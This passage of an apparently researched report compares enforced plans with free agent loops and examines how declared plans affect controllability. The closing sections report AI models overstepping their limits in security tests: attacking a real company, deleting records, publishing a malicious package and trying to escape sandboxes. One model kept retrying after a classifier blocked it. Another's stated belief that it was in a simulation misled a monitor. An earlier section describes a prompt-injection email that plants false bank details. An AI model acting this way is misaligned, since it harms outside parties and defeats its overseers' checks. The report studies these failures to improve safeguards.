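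### Plans that nothing enforces

Adding a plan to a loop's prompt had little effect on success. The largest gain over a loop without a plan was 4.4 points, and the largest loss was 2.4. The models often didn't follow the plans, so these results are weak evidence of how much enforcing a plan would lower success.

Oota and colleagues wrote a program to check whether agents carried out the declared steps in order. It allowed extra actions between steps, but every step it could check had to appear. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed.

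| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

On three of the four benchmarks, agents departed from the plan in most runs, regardless of model. They followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed between 37% and 50% of plans with four or five steps, depending on the model, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none with eight or more.

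Some of this decline occurs because the program fails any run that misses a step. If an agent had an independent 85% chance of following each step, it would complete 44% of five-step plans and 27% of eight-step plans. The decline on ALFWorld was steeper than that.

The exact percentages are uncertain because people also disagree about whether an agent has followed its plan. Two annotators who reviewed 100 ALFWorld runs gave the same answer in 71% of cases, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The program agreed with each annotator about as well, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. Departing from a plan is not always a mistake, because an agent may find that a step is no longer necessary.

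Better-looking plans also did not lead to much more success. A separate model scored ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next, and the correlation between a plan's score and the agent's success never exceeded 0.18. With DeepSeek-V4, sequential plans scored an average of 2.84 and completed 64% of tasks in these runs, while search plans scored 2.53 and completed 91%. Search's extra attempts help explain its success, but the correlation was also weak within each design. Choosing the plan that reads best is therefore a poor way to recover the task success lost by fixing a plan in advance.

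### How the mix of tasks determines the cost

The studies are easier to reconcile if one separates static tasks from dynamic ones. Let s be the share of tasks that are dynamic. The expected loss from using a fixed plan is then

expected loss = (1 − s) × loss on static tasks + s × loss on dynamic tasks,

where each loss is the loop's success rate minus the fixed plan's. A negative loss means that the fixed plan does better.

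The same fixed-plan design can lose much more task success on one benchmark than on another, depending on how many of the tasks are dynamic. Suppose it loses 53 points on dynamic tasks, as CaMeL does on AgentDyn with GPT-4o, and an assumed 5 points on static ones. If 6% of tasks are dynamic, as in AgentDojo, the expected loss is 0.94 × 5 + 0.06 × 53, or about 8 points. If half are dynamic, it is 29 points.

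The table also includes two other cases. In the first, a more flexible design loses only 23 points on dynamic tasks, as DRIFT did with GPT-4o. In the second, a workflow completes no dynamic tasks but beats the loop by 8 points on static tasks, the workflow's average lead in the study by Kumar and colleagues.

| Share of dynamic tasks | Fixed plan: loses 5 and 53 | Flexible plan: loses 5 and 23 | Tuned workflow: gains 8, loses 53 |
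|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8-point loss | 6-point loss | 4-point gain |
| 25% | 17-point loss | 10-point loss | 7-point loss |
| 50% | 29-point loss | 14-point loss | 23-point loss |
| 100% | 53-point loss | 23-point loss | 53-point loss |

The tuned workflow breaks even when about 13% of tasks are dynamic. These figures combine results from different models and benchmarks, so they show how much the task mix matters and are not forecasts for any particular system. The assumed 5-point loss on static tasks may be too high, because full plans did about as well as step-by-step planning on the lookup questions.

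The loss on dynamic tasks also depends on how many of them the loop would have completed. For a design that completes none, the loss on AgentDyn was 53 points with GPT-4o and 72 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the models in these comparisons are weaker than the best available in December 2026, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for current frontier models.

The value of s in real use is uncertain. Kumar and colleagues cite research finding that deployed agents usually run hand-coded workflows instead of ReAct loops, which suggests that many useful tasks are static. But companies may deploy agents mainly where fixed steps work, in which case the research leaves out the tasks where fixed steps fail.

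Software engineering makes up a large share of tool calls to Anthropic's models, which suggests that fixed plans would fail on more tasks, because the next step in debugging often depends on the result of the last. But an agent repairing code in a loop may make dozens of calls for one request, so software engineering's share of tool calls may overstate its share of tasks. A company could estimate its own s by reviewing the successful runs of an unconstrained agent and counting how many a planner could have written out from the request alone.

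The loss in task success would also depend on the planner, because plans with branches or coarser steps fail on fewer tasks. For example, if a bank regularly asks for a one-time password, a planner given this information can add a branch to fetch the password.

A system could avoid much of the loss by using fixed plans for static tasks and loops for dynamic ones, but it would have to identify each task's type beforehand. Oota and colleagues asked models to choose among the four enforced designs for each task. The models' choices led to no more success than shuffling those choices randomly among the tasks. Worked examples often helped, most of all with DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, where success rose from 66% to 81% when the model could reason before choosing.

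It is also unclear how much choosing the best design for each task would help. Choosing among the four designs in hindsight completed up to 24 percentage points more tasks than always using the best single design, but it also gave the agent four chances at each task. When the researchers ran the best single design three times and counted a task as completed if any run succeeded, the difference shrank to within 3 points in either direction. The plain loop was not among the options, so the study did not test whether a model could learn when to abandon a fixed plan for a loop.

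## Whether the cost falls or grows as models improve

Most comparisons of plans and loops have used models weaker than the best available in December 2026. If agents lose more by following a fixed plan as models improve, those results understate the current loss, and if they lose less, the results overstate it.

### Two predictions

One prediction is that the autonomy cost grows as models improve. Stronger models need less prescribed structure, so a plan that prevents a weak model's mistakes hinders a strong one. This is a version of the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the task.

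The cost could instead shrink, because stronger models write better plans. A stronger model may plan for more surprises, such as a bank's request for a one-time password, without being told about them. But it can't identify which line of a program is faulty before anyone has run the tests.

Let L be the share of tasks that a loop completes and P the share that a fixed plan completes. The cost is L − P, so it grows if a better model raises L by more than P. P also has a ceiling, because even a perfect planner can't specify steps that depend on unknown facts. Suppose the best possible plan, with every reasonable branch, could complete 70% of a set of tasks:

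| Model | Loop (L) | Fixed plan (P) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| Strong | 80% | 45% | 35 points |
| Nearly perfect | 98% | 68% | 30 points |

In this made-up example, the autonomy cost first grows because the loop improves faster than the planner, then shrinks as the planner catches up, so both predictions could be right at different times. The cost never falls much below 30 points.

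### Coding agents from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, some of the best systems for repairing software used a fixed workflow. The best known, Agentless, locates the code to change, writes repairs, and validates them to choose one.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) compiles public scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The table shows the percentage that Agentless and three agent loops each solved.

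| Model | Agentless | SWE-agent | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 23.2 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8 | 49.0 | 53.0 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 63.2 | – | 52.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 72.4 | 70.4 | 64.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 73.2 | – | 67.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | 77.6 | 76.8 |

Agentless beat SWE-agent by almost 16 points with GPT-4o but by less than 2 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with which OpenHands scored slightly higher than both. The narrower gap fits the bitter-lesson prediction, although SWE-agent had also gained new tools. The survey gives no Agentless scores for later Claude models, so the direct comparison between a fixed workflow and a loop ends just as the models start to improve rapidly.

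The later scores do show that a strong model needs little structure. Mini-SWE-agent is a loop of about 100 lines that gives the model a command line and leaves nearly everything else to it. Its score rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.6% with GPT-5.5. The SWE-agent team built special tools and interfaces for its 2024 agent but now considers many of them unnecessary. SWE-bench uses the mini-SWE-agent loop to compare models on equal terms.

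Commercial coding agents are far larger, but Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) found in *Harness Engineering* that the extra code mostly serves other purposes, such as safety, error recovery, cost management and extensions. None of this shows how a fixed plan would perform with the same models.

Guo and colleagues also report how much the choice of scaffold affected each model's score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together ranged from 73.2% to 77.6% among open scaffolds. The spread appears to have shrunk from 20 points to about 4, which would suggest that scaffolds now hardly matter.

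Most of that change comes from how the scores were grouped. The 33.6% entry dates from June 2024, before the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that other entries used. Without that entry, the range is 49.0% to 53.6%, or less than 5 points. The Opus figures combine two models and leave out mini-SWE-agent's score with Opus 4. With that score included, Opus 4 alone ranges from 67.6% to 73.2%, slightly wider than the corrected range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

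Scores near the top of a benchmark also have less room to differ. SWE-agent's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 10.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 7.5 with Sonnet 4 and 5.6 with Opus 4. As a share of the problems mini-SWE-agent failed to solve, the lead went from 22% to 21% and then 17%, so the richer scaffold kept most of its relative advantage.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a command line, scores still varied widely between scaffolds. Among 20 models with at least three scaffolds each, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0% to 76.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.4% to 80.2%. The public submissions can also differ in prompts, budgets and software versions, so the gaps don't measure the effect of an agent's freedom to choose its actions.

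### Workflows and loops with the same models

*Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled test. It had models guide simulated robots through buildings they had not seen, following written directions. In the free loop, the model received one camera view at a time and decided when to look, move forward, turn or stop. In two existing workflows, SmartWay and O2C-Nav, developers had fixed when to consult the model and how to use its answers. The table gives the percentage of 100 routes completed.

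| Model | Free loop | SmartWay | O2C-Nav | Better workflow compared with loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.3 | 38 | 41 | +1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.0 | 49 | 54 | +8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 56.7 | 45 | 58 | +1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.7 | 52 | 61 | −9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.7 | 59 | 72 | −4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3 | 65 | 69 | −13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 62 | 62 | −21 |

Weaker models did at least as well in a workflow as in the loop, while stronger models did better in the loop. Workflows also improved with better models, but by less. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, O2C-Nav gained 18 points and the loop gained 30.

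Ranking the models by their loop scores exaggerates this pattern, because a model that happens to suit the loop will both rank higher and lose more in a workflow. Ordering them by release avoids this problem. GPT-5.5 gained 8 points from the better workflow and GPT-5.6 gained 1, while the two stronger GPT-6 models lost 9 and 4. The small differences are uncertain because the workflow scores appear to come from single runs.

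The comparison also provides little evidence about plans written in advance. Both workflows fix the procedure around each decision, but they call the model during the journey, so the route still depends on what the robot sees. The loop and the workflows also differ in what input the model receives and how the software manages its context.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé found a similar pattern in machine learning in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026). Their agents entered past data-science competitions, with the same model, hardware and 24-hour limit for each scaffold. The simplest scaffold, Malena, was a single long session in which the model decided what to try next. With the open model GLM 5.2, Malena earned a medal in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of the more elaborate systems tested.

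MLEvolve, which searches through possible solutions in a prescribed way, led with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that weaker models still benefit from hand-written workflows and that training models as coding agents replaces this help. They fixed bugs in the competing systems and tried different settings for them, but acknowledge that they may have tuned their own more carefully. Malena's freedom also raised its model usage cost to about $12 per run, six times one rival's, because it kept resending its growing history.

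Oota and colleagues' results fit this pattern too, since their fixed plans helped Gemma 4 far more than DeepSeek-V4.

Some evidence supports the better-planner prediction. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) compared models that answered in a single response with the same models working in a loop. A single response resembles a predeclared plan because the model commits to its solution before seeing any results. The loop raised the pass rate by 65 points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 52 for a 9-billion-parameter one, and 24 for a 27-billion-parameter one. The largest model gained less mainly because it already did well without feedback. The 2-billion-parameter models also gained little, because they couldn't use the tools reliably.

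The benefit of feedback therefore rose and then fell, as in the made-up example. But this pattern depends on how difficult the tasks are. In the data-science competitions, even the strongest models did much better when they could run code and inspect the data instead of submitting a complete script.

### Structure that helps and restriction that binds

Many of these scaffolds both help the model, with tools, records, advice or checks, and restrict what it may do. A model can stop needing the help while the restriction still hinders it, or still need the help when no restriction is necessary.

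Some kinds of help place almost no restriction on an agent. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed in *ReCreate* that coding agents often saved their changes in a way that left the submitted repair empty. Adding a check before submission could raise the pass rate by more than 2% while leaving the agent free to choose its repair.

Zhou and colleagues separated the effects of help and restriction by adding a trained tool that suggests waypoints, or places to walk to. Some agents could move only to suggested waypoints, while others could also use basic movements. The table gives the percentage of routes completed.

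| Model | Basic movements only | Waypoints only | Choice of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.0 | 59 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68.3 | 69 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.7 | 70 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3 | 83.7 | 85.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 81 | 83 |

Weak models benefited most from being restricted to waypoints. Qwen3.5-4B, which is not in the table, went from 5% to 43%. Haiku 5.5 also did better when it had to use waypoints than when they were optional. Fable 5 gained about 9 points from the waypoint tool and Opus 5 about 7, but only when they could choose whether to use it.

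Restricting the robot to waypoints only slightly reduced how many routes the strongest models completed. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 completed 81% to 84% of routes with waypoints alone, but only 62% to 69% in the workflows, which also use waypoints. Limiting how the robot moved therefore can't explain most of the loss in the workflows. More of it probably came from the rest of the workflow, including its fixed decision procedure.

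Optional help doesn't always improve an agent's results. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, to choose 10,000 training examples for another model from a pool of 665,000. That model's average test score was 33.7 when the agent worked freely, 33.8 when it was offered a list of strategies, and 33.6 when it was offered summaries of research papers. The agent mentioned more ambitious methods but still mostly made small adjustments to the mix of data sources.

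Requiring the agent to adapt a published method in every round produced the best single result, 34.9, and an average of 34.0. Requiring it to justify each change with evidence lowered the average to 32.9. The averages are uncertain because each condition had only three sessions, but the requirements clearly changed what the agent tried. The agent could still choose the method and respond to results, so an agent can be required to follow a procedure without being held to a fixed plan.

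*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) offers the clearest evidence that a recent model can still benefit from a supplied procedure. Rodionov compared a general agent with one designed for ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games whose rules players must discover. The specialised agent had a scaffold that organised past observations by level and attempt, required a written model of the game, and controlled when to restart, but it received no extra rules or solutions. The specialised agent scored higher, even when both agents used GPT-5.6 Sol.

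Rodionov then changed only one thing, having a script handle restarts. The general agent already had the rule that it should restart after losing, but it was now instructed to leave this to the script. This closed about 34% to 60% of the gap between the two agents. The gain may partly come from additional computation, which the experiment did not control for. The agent still chose every move in the game, so the result supports having a script take over a routine decision rather than planning the game in advance.

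Better models can also benefit more from help. In maze games, practice levels lowered the scores of agents running GPT-5.5 but raised those of agents running GPT-5.6 Sol at one reasoning setting. At a higher setting, the effects on GPT-5.6 Sol agents were small and mixed.

A scaffold can also change results without changing how much freedom an agent has. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on CORE-Bench, where they must reproduce published scientific results from the original code and data. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of 39 tasks in OpenAI's Codex scaffold but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent, solving all the tasks there and 92.3% in Claude Code.

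The same model used different strategies with different scaffolds. GPT-5.4 read answers from images of charts in 1% of runs with Codex and 56% with CORE-Agent. It often did this after giving up on running the original code, and in those cases it was right only about half the time. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) also found that scaffolds strongly influence how models read and edit code. All the CORE-Bench scaffolds let the model choose its steps, so a gap of more than 40 points can arise without a fixed plan. A similar gap between a workflow and a loop is therefore weak evidence about the cost of fixing the steps in advance, unless the two are otherwise alike.

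### Whether a model can learn what its scaffold provides

The bitter-lesson prediction assumes that models eventually learn to do what their scaffolds did for them. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, examine when this is possible. They ran a model inside a scaffold that called it repeatedly, then trained a second model on the results to do the same work without the scaffold.

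A second model of the same size, working alone, usually scored lower than the model with a scaffold. On competition mathematics, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 43.6% when a scaffold combined 85 calls to it. A trained copy working alone levelled off near 36%, but a 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap. In smaller experiments, a longer chain of reasoning or a simpler scaffold also helped.

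The proof uses the problem of deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another by following one-way links. The model only determines whether a particular link exists. The scaffold keeps a list of the points it has reached, queries the model about the links leading from them, and continues until it finds the destination or runs out of new points. Each question is easy, but combining the answers can take many steps.

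If a model has a fixed number of layers and must solve the whole problem alone with only a short chain of reasoning, it can perform only computations in a class called TC⁰. Finding a path is among the hardest problems in another class, NL. If TC⁰ does not contain NL, as most complexity theorists believe, no such model can solve every case, however much it trains on the scaffold's records.

The proof doesn't apply to a model that reasons at length, and an agent that can write and run a program could do the search itself. Brilliantov and colleagues observed something similar in Malena, which explored unusual techniques and then focused on improving its score, without a scaffold directing the search.

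The theory therefore supports the bitter-lesson prediction for a fixed set of tasks, since a larger model can get the benefit of a given scaffold without using it. Harder tasks may make a scaffold useful again. But the theory is about scaffolds that help a model, and the scaffold in the proof chooses each question after seeing earlier answers. The theory gives no reason to think that a model can overcome a plan that prevents it from using new information.

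### An experiment that could decide between the predictions

Researchers could settle the matter by running the same two designs, an enforced plan and a free loop, with several generations of models on the same dynamic tasks. Both designs would need the same tools, information, budget and opportunities to ask a user for approval. The quantity to measure is the change in cost between an old model and a new one:

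change in cost = (L_new − P_new) − (L_old − P_old).

A positive result would support the bitter-lesson prediction, and a negative result would support the better-planner prediction. The tasks would need to be hard enough that the newest model still fails often in the loop. Otherwise, the autonomy cost could shrink only because the success rate in the loop has reached its maximum.

Testing plans with and without branches would show whether better models foresee more of what can go wrong. Pairing an old planner with a new executor, and a new planner with an old executor, would show whether any improvement comes from better plans or from better work within each step. Researchers should also report how many tasks no plan could have completed, because better planning can't prevent those failures.

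Such an experiment needs many tasks because it compares four success rates. If each rate is near 50% and the runs are independent, the standard error of the change is about 1/√n for n tasks. That is 13 points with AgentDyn's 60 tasks, so a change of 10 points could easily be due to chance, and 5 points with 400 tasks. Repeated runs on the same tasks would help too.

AgentDyn has suitable tasks, but CaMeL scored zero with every model, so its results show only how the loop improved. DRIFT's losses on AgentDyn show no steady trend from older to newer models. A better test would use an enforced plan with coarse steps or branches that completes at least some dynamic tasks with the oldest model, so that the plan's success rate could either rise or fall with newer models.

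## Whether a declared plan makes an agent controllable

Developers who fix an agent's steps in advance, accepting that it will complete fewer tasks, expect more control in return. The gain differs across the four parts of controllability: predicting, restricting, checking and stopping what the agent does.

### What each design offers

| | Enforced plan | Plan that nothing enforces | Free loop |
|---|---|---|---|
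| Predict | People can read every action in advance, but not all its inputs or its effects | People get a forecast, which is often wrong | People know only the agent's tools and limits |
| Restrict | Software blocks any unlisted action | Only separate permissions restrict the agent | Only separate permissions restrict the agent |
| Check | Reviewers can read the plan beforehand and the log afterwards | The same, but they must also compare the two | Reviewers can read the log and the agent's written reasoning |
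| Stop | The run ends when the steps run out | A person, a monitor or a turn limit has to intervene if the agent doesn't finish | The same |

The clearest advantage of an enforced plan is that it restricts what the agent can do. Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from unenforced plans, so such a plan can even mislead people about what the agent will do.

Even an enforced plan predicts an agent's actions better than their effects. Someone who reads "delete everything in the temporary folder" in a plan knows what the agent will do, but not whether a colleague has saved the only copy of a report there.

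Checking an agent's behaviour depends more on good records than on fixed steps. Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, call a system controllable to the extent that people can observe, configure, reproduce and compare its behaviour. They compared a fixed workflow for finding the datasets mentioned in research papers with two agents that could assess their results and try again. The fixed workflow could not detect when it had missed a dataset. The agents had explicit retry limits and logged their tool calls, assessments and use of memory.

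Those two agents still followed a fixed order of stages. The researchers have designed a third agent that chooses its next tool freely and keeps the same kind of log, but they have not reported results for it. They ran each system they tested only once, on at most 50 papers, so the study is stronger evidence for how to record an agent's behaviour than for which design is more controllable.

A declared plan makes stopping simpler because it ends on its own if any loops in it have limits. Interrupting an agent halfway can cause harm under any design. For example, if an agent is stopped after cancelling an old insurance policy but before buying the new one, the user has no cover. With a plan, the user can at least see which steps remain.

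### What an enforced plan still permits

A declared plan leaves gaps in control. With the tampered invoice from Acme, for example, an agent can make exactly the planned payment but send it to the wrong account.

Harm can also come through what the user reads. Suppose the plan is to read an email and show the user a summary, and an instruction hidden in the email causes the agent to write in the summary that a supplier has changed its bank details. The agent has taken no harmful action, but the user may now ask it to pay the new account. Because the account number came from the user, the planner will write it into the next plan as a trusted value, and the enforcing software will then protect the attacker's number from tampering.

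Enforcement doesn't correct a planner that misunderstands the request either. A misaligned planner, one whose aims conflict with the user's, could write a harmful plan that looks reasonable, and the software would carry it out exactly as written.

Broad steps constrain an agent the least. If each step of a five-step plan lets the agent choose among ten commands, the plan permits 10⁵ = 100,000 sequences but looks as short to a reviewer as a plan that permits only one. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that reads an instruction to install a malicious package that seems relevant to its task. A step such as "install whatever the program needs" would let the agent install it. Naming every package in the plan would prevent this, but the planner often can't know the names until the program fails to run.

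### Committing to a plan when facts are missing

A planner that lacks some facts must either guess them or stop planning where its knowledge runs out. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared these two approaches. The main test was Coin Collector, a nine-room text game in which the agent knows which room contains a coin but not how the rooms connect.

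A cautious agent used only the connections it had seen. It planned as far as an unexplored room, went there, looked around and extended its plan. A committed agent guessed all the missing connections and wrote a complete route to the coin. It replaced that route only when the game rejected a move. In some tests, committed agents also received hints about the layout, for example that one room lies west of another 83% of the time.

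The researchers tried two ways of producing plans. The model either wrote the actions itself or wrote a formal description of the rooms, from which conventional planning software worked out the route. The table averages the results for 100 problems and three models (DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B). A failed attempt usually means the game rejected a move.

| Who works out the route | Approach | Problems solved | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
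|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Cautious | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Model | Committed, no hints | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Model | Committed, with hints | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Planning software | Cautious | 91% | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| Planning software | Committed, no hints | 91% | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Planning software | Committed, with hints | 90% | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Committed and cautious agents solved about the same share of problems, but the committed ones failed far more often along the way. Committed agents used about 40% fewer model calls than cautious agents with hints, but less than 20% fewer without them. The difference in failures grew with route length. When the model wrote the route itself without hints, committed agents failed 1.9 times on routes of two moves and 4.2 times on routes of five or six, while cautious agents failed less than 0.1 times at every length.

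Commitment can therefore make an agent both more predictable and less safe. An observer could read a committed agent's whole route before it moved, but the route often relied on a wrong guess. The agents recovered because they could write a new plan after each failure. A design like Girrens and Wang's, which ends the run at the first error, would have left many of these problems unsolved.

In 20% of the committed agents' planning rounds, a move succeeded but led to a different room from the one named in the plan. The agent then continued through the plan, wrong about where it was. A later move nearly always failed, which exposed the mistake. Other systems may not expose such mistakes so reliably. An email system will usually accept a message to the wrong person, and the agent may continue as if the right person had received it.

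The agents also tended to treat likely connections as certain. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes included a connection suggested by a hint in its description of the rooms, even after seeing that the connection wasn't there. Huang and colleagues calculated the hints from the test problems themselves, so the hints were accurate. They did not test outdated or false hints, which could cause more failures.

Only committed agents received hints, so the 40% saving combines the benefits of information and commitment. A rejected move in the game does no damage, so the failure counts measure how often agents acted on wrong assumptions, and only indirectly how much harm they might do. In a second test, based on the household game ALFWorld, cautious agents again failed less often when the model wrote the plan, but they failed more often when planning software wrote it. Huang and colleagues attribute the large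 number of failures with planning software to the difficulty of ALFWorld.

The researchers recommend committing to a plan where information is reliable and mistakes are easy to undo, as on a familiar website, and being cautious where mistakes have serious consequences, as in a laboratory procedure. One compromise was to start with a full plan and become cautious after a set number of failures. When the model wrote the plan, this reduced failures with almost no increase in model calls.

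### Whether people can judge a plan before it runs

The study of everyday assistants by He and colleagues gives little support for relying on people to catch a bad plan before the agent carries it out. Each participant worked on six tasks with an assistant based on GPT-3.5, and three of the six plans had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action as the assistant worked, some could do both, and some neither.

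The second column below gives the share of people who trusted the plan, among those who could not edit it. The other columns give the share of runs with a correct result.

| Task and plan | Trusted the plan | No involvement | Edited plan | Supervised actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange, flawed | 84% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment, flawed | 84% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
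| TV repair, flawed | 94% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms, correct | 96% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights, correct | 85% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan, correct | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

On average, people trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones. If they had approved the plans they trusted, half of the approved plans would have been flawed, the same share as before the review. Trusting the flawed plan mattered less in the credit card task, where the assistant usually succeeded despite the flaw. But most people also trusted the currency plan, which could not succeed without changes because it put two transactions into one step and the assistant could take only one action per step.

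People who could edit only the plan got the right result in 47% of runs overall, compared with 54% for people who could not intervene. He et al. found no significant overall difference between the four groups, so the gap may be due to chance.

The trip to Japan shows a different limit. The plan was correct, but when carrying out the second step, the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Nobody could have found this error by reading the plan. Supervising the actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, but most people still missed the problem.

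The participants were crowd workers using a model that is now very old to handle simulated money and travel. A newer planner would make fewer obvious mistakes, but its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot. An expert reviewing a plan in their own field could do much better.

Reviewing plans also takes effort. Participants involved in planning reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. This could contribute to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request because they have approved so many harmless ones. The study took roughly half an hour, too short to show much about habits that form over months.

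Experienced Claude Code users use automatic approval more than less experienced users do. This could be a sign of fatigue, or they may have learned when the agent is reliable. A better test of fatigue would hide a few harmful requests among many harmless ones and measure whether people caught fewer of them over time.

Approving one plan instead of twenty separate actions may reduce reviewer fatigue, but the reviewer must decide before seeing any results.

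### Which constraint would have stopped the 2026 test incidents

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examines four cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to retrieve a secret from a practice target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Their instructions also didn't specify which systems they could attack. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

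Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise included it, then downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

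A detailed enough plan would have ruled out publishing a package. But capture-the-flag is a dynamic task in which the agent has to find a weakness before anyone can specify how to exploit it, so a workable plan would have needed broad steps, such as "examine the target, find a weakness and retrieve the secret". Opus 4.7 could have followed those steps and still attacked the wrong company.

Permissions would have addressed the problem more directly. If software had allowed connections only to the practice machines, the agents could have chosen their own steps without reaching outside systems. Xiang and colleagues note that developers can enforce a policy at levels including individual tools, the operating system and the network. A network policy works whether or not the model identifies its target correctly. Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had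 been isolated as intended.

An agent cannot be fully cut off from the network when its task requires the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes separate tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people or organisations. Preventing this while keeping access would have required narrower rules about which sites the model could contact and what it could do there.

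Monitoring could also have helped. Anthropic tested what Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a classifier to block dangerous actions one at a time, would have blocked in three of Anthropic's own incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's. In a few reruns, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions after a block, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target.

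Another monitor, designed to review records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in its first report on the incidents by relying on the models' stated beliefs. It later found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real.

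People who check an agent by reading its reasoning face the same risk, and so do people who review declared plans, because the planner also writes the explanation that makes its plan look reasonable. A rule about which machines the agent may contact doesn't depend on any explanation.

### Training models to respect limits

Developers could instead train models to stay within limits on their own, which would leave agents free to choose their steps. One of Anthropic's methods is to make an ordinary training task impossible for a legitimate reason and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

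Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few early exercises of this type and one without. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, Anthropic trained a partly finished version of Mythos 5 on a broader set of exercises. It then scored how readily the model argued its way past rules or evidence, from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

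Anthropic also recreated parts of the incidents in simulations. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each Claude model took a severely harmful action in a capture-the-flag exercise, or tried to escape its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) during ordinary software work.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Tried to leave sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
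| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Newer models tried to leave the sandbox much less often than older ones, but harmful actions in the capture-the-flag exercise show no such trend. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.7, and look much better only when compared with Mythos 5, which was unusually bad.

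The same caution applies to the latest results. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Part of this large drop reflects the choice of Mythos 5 as the baseline, since Opus 5.5 had already reached 3.3%.

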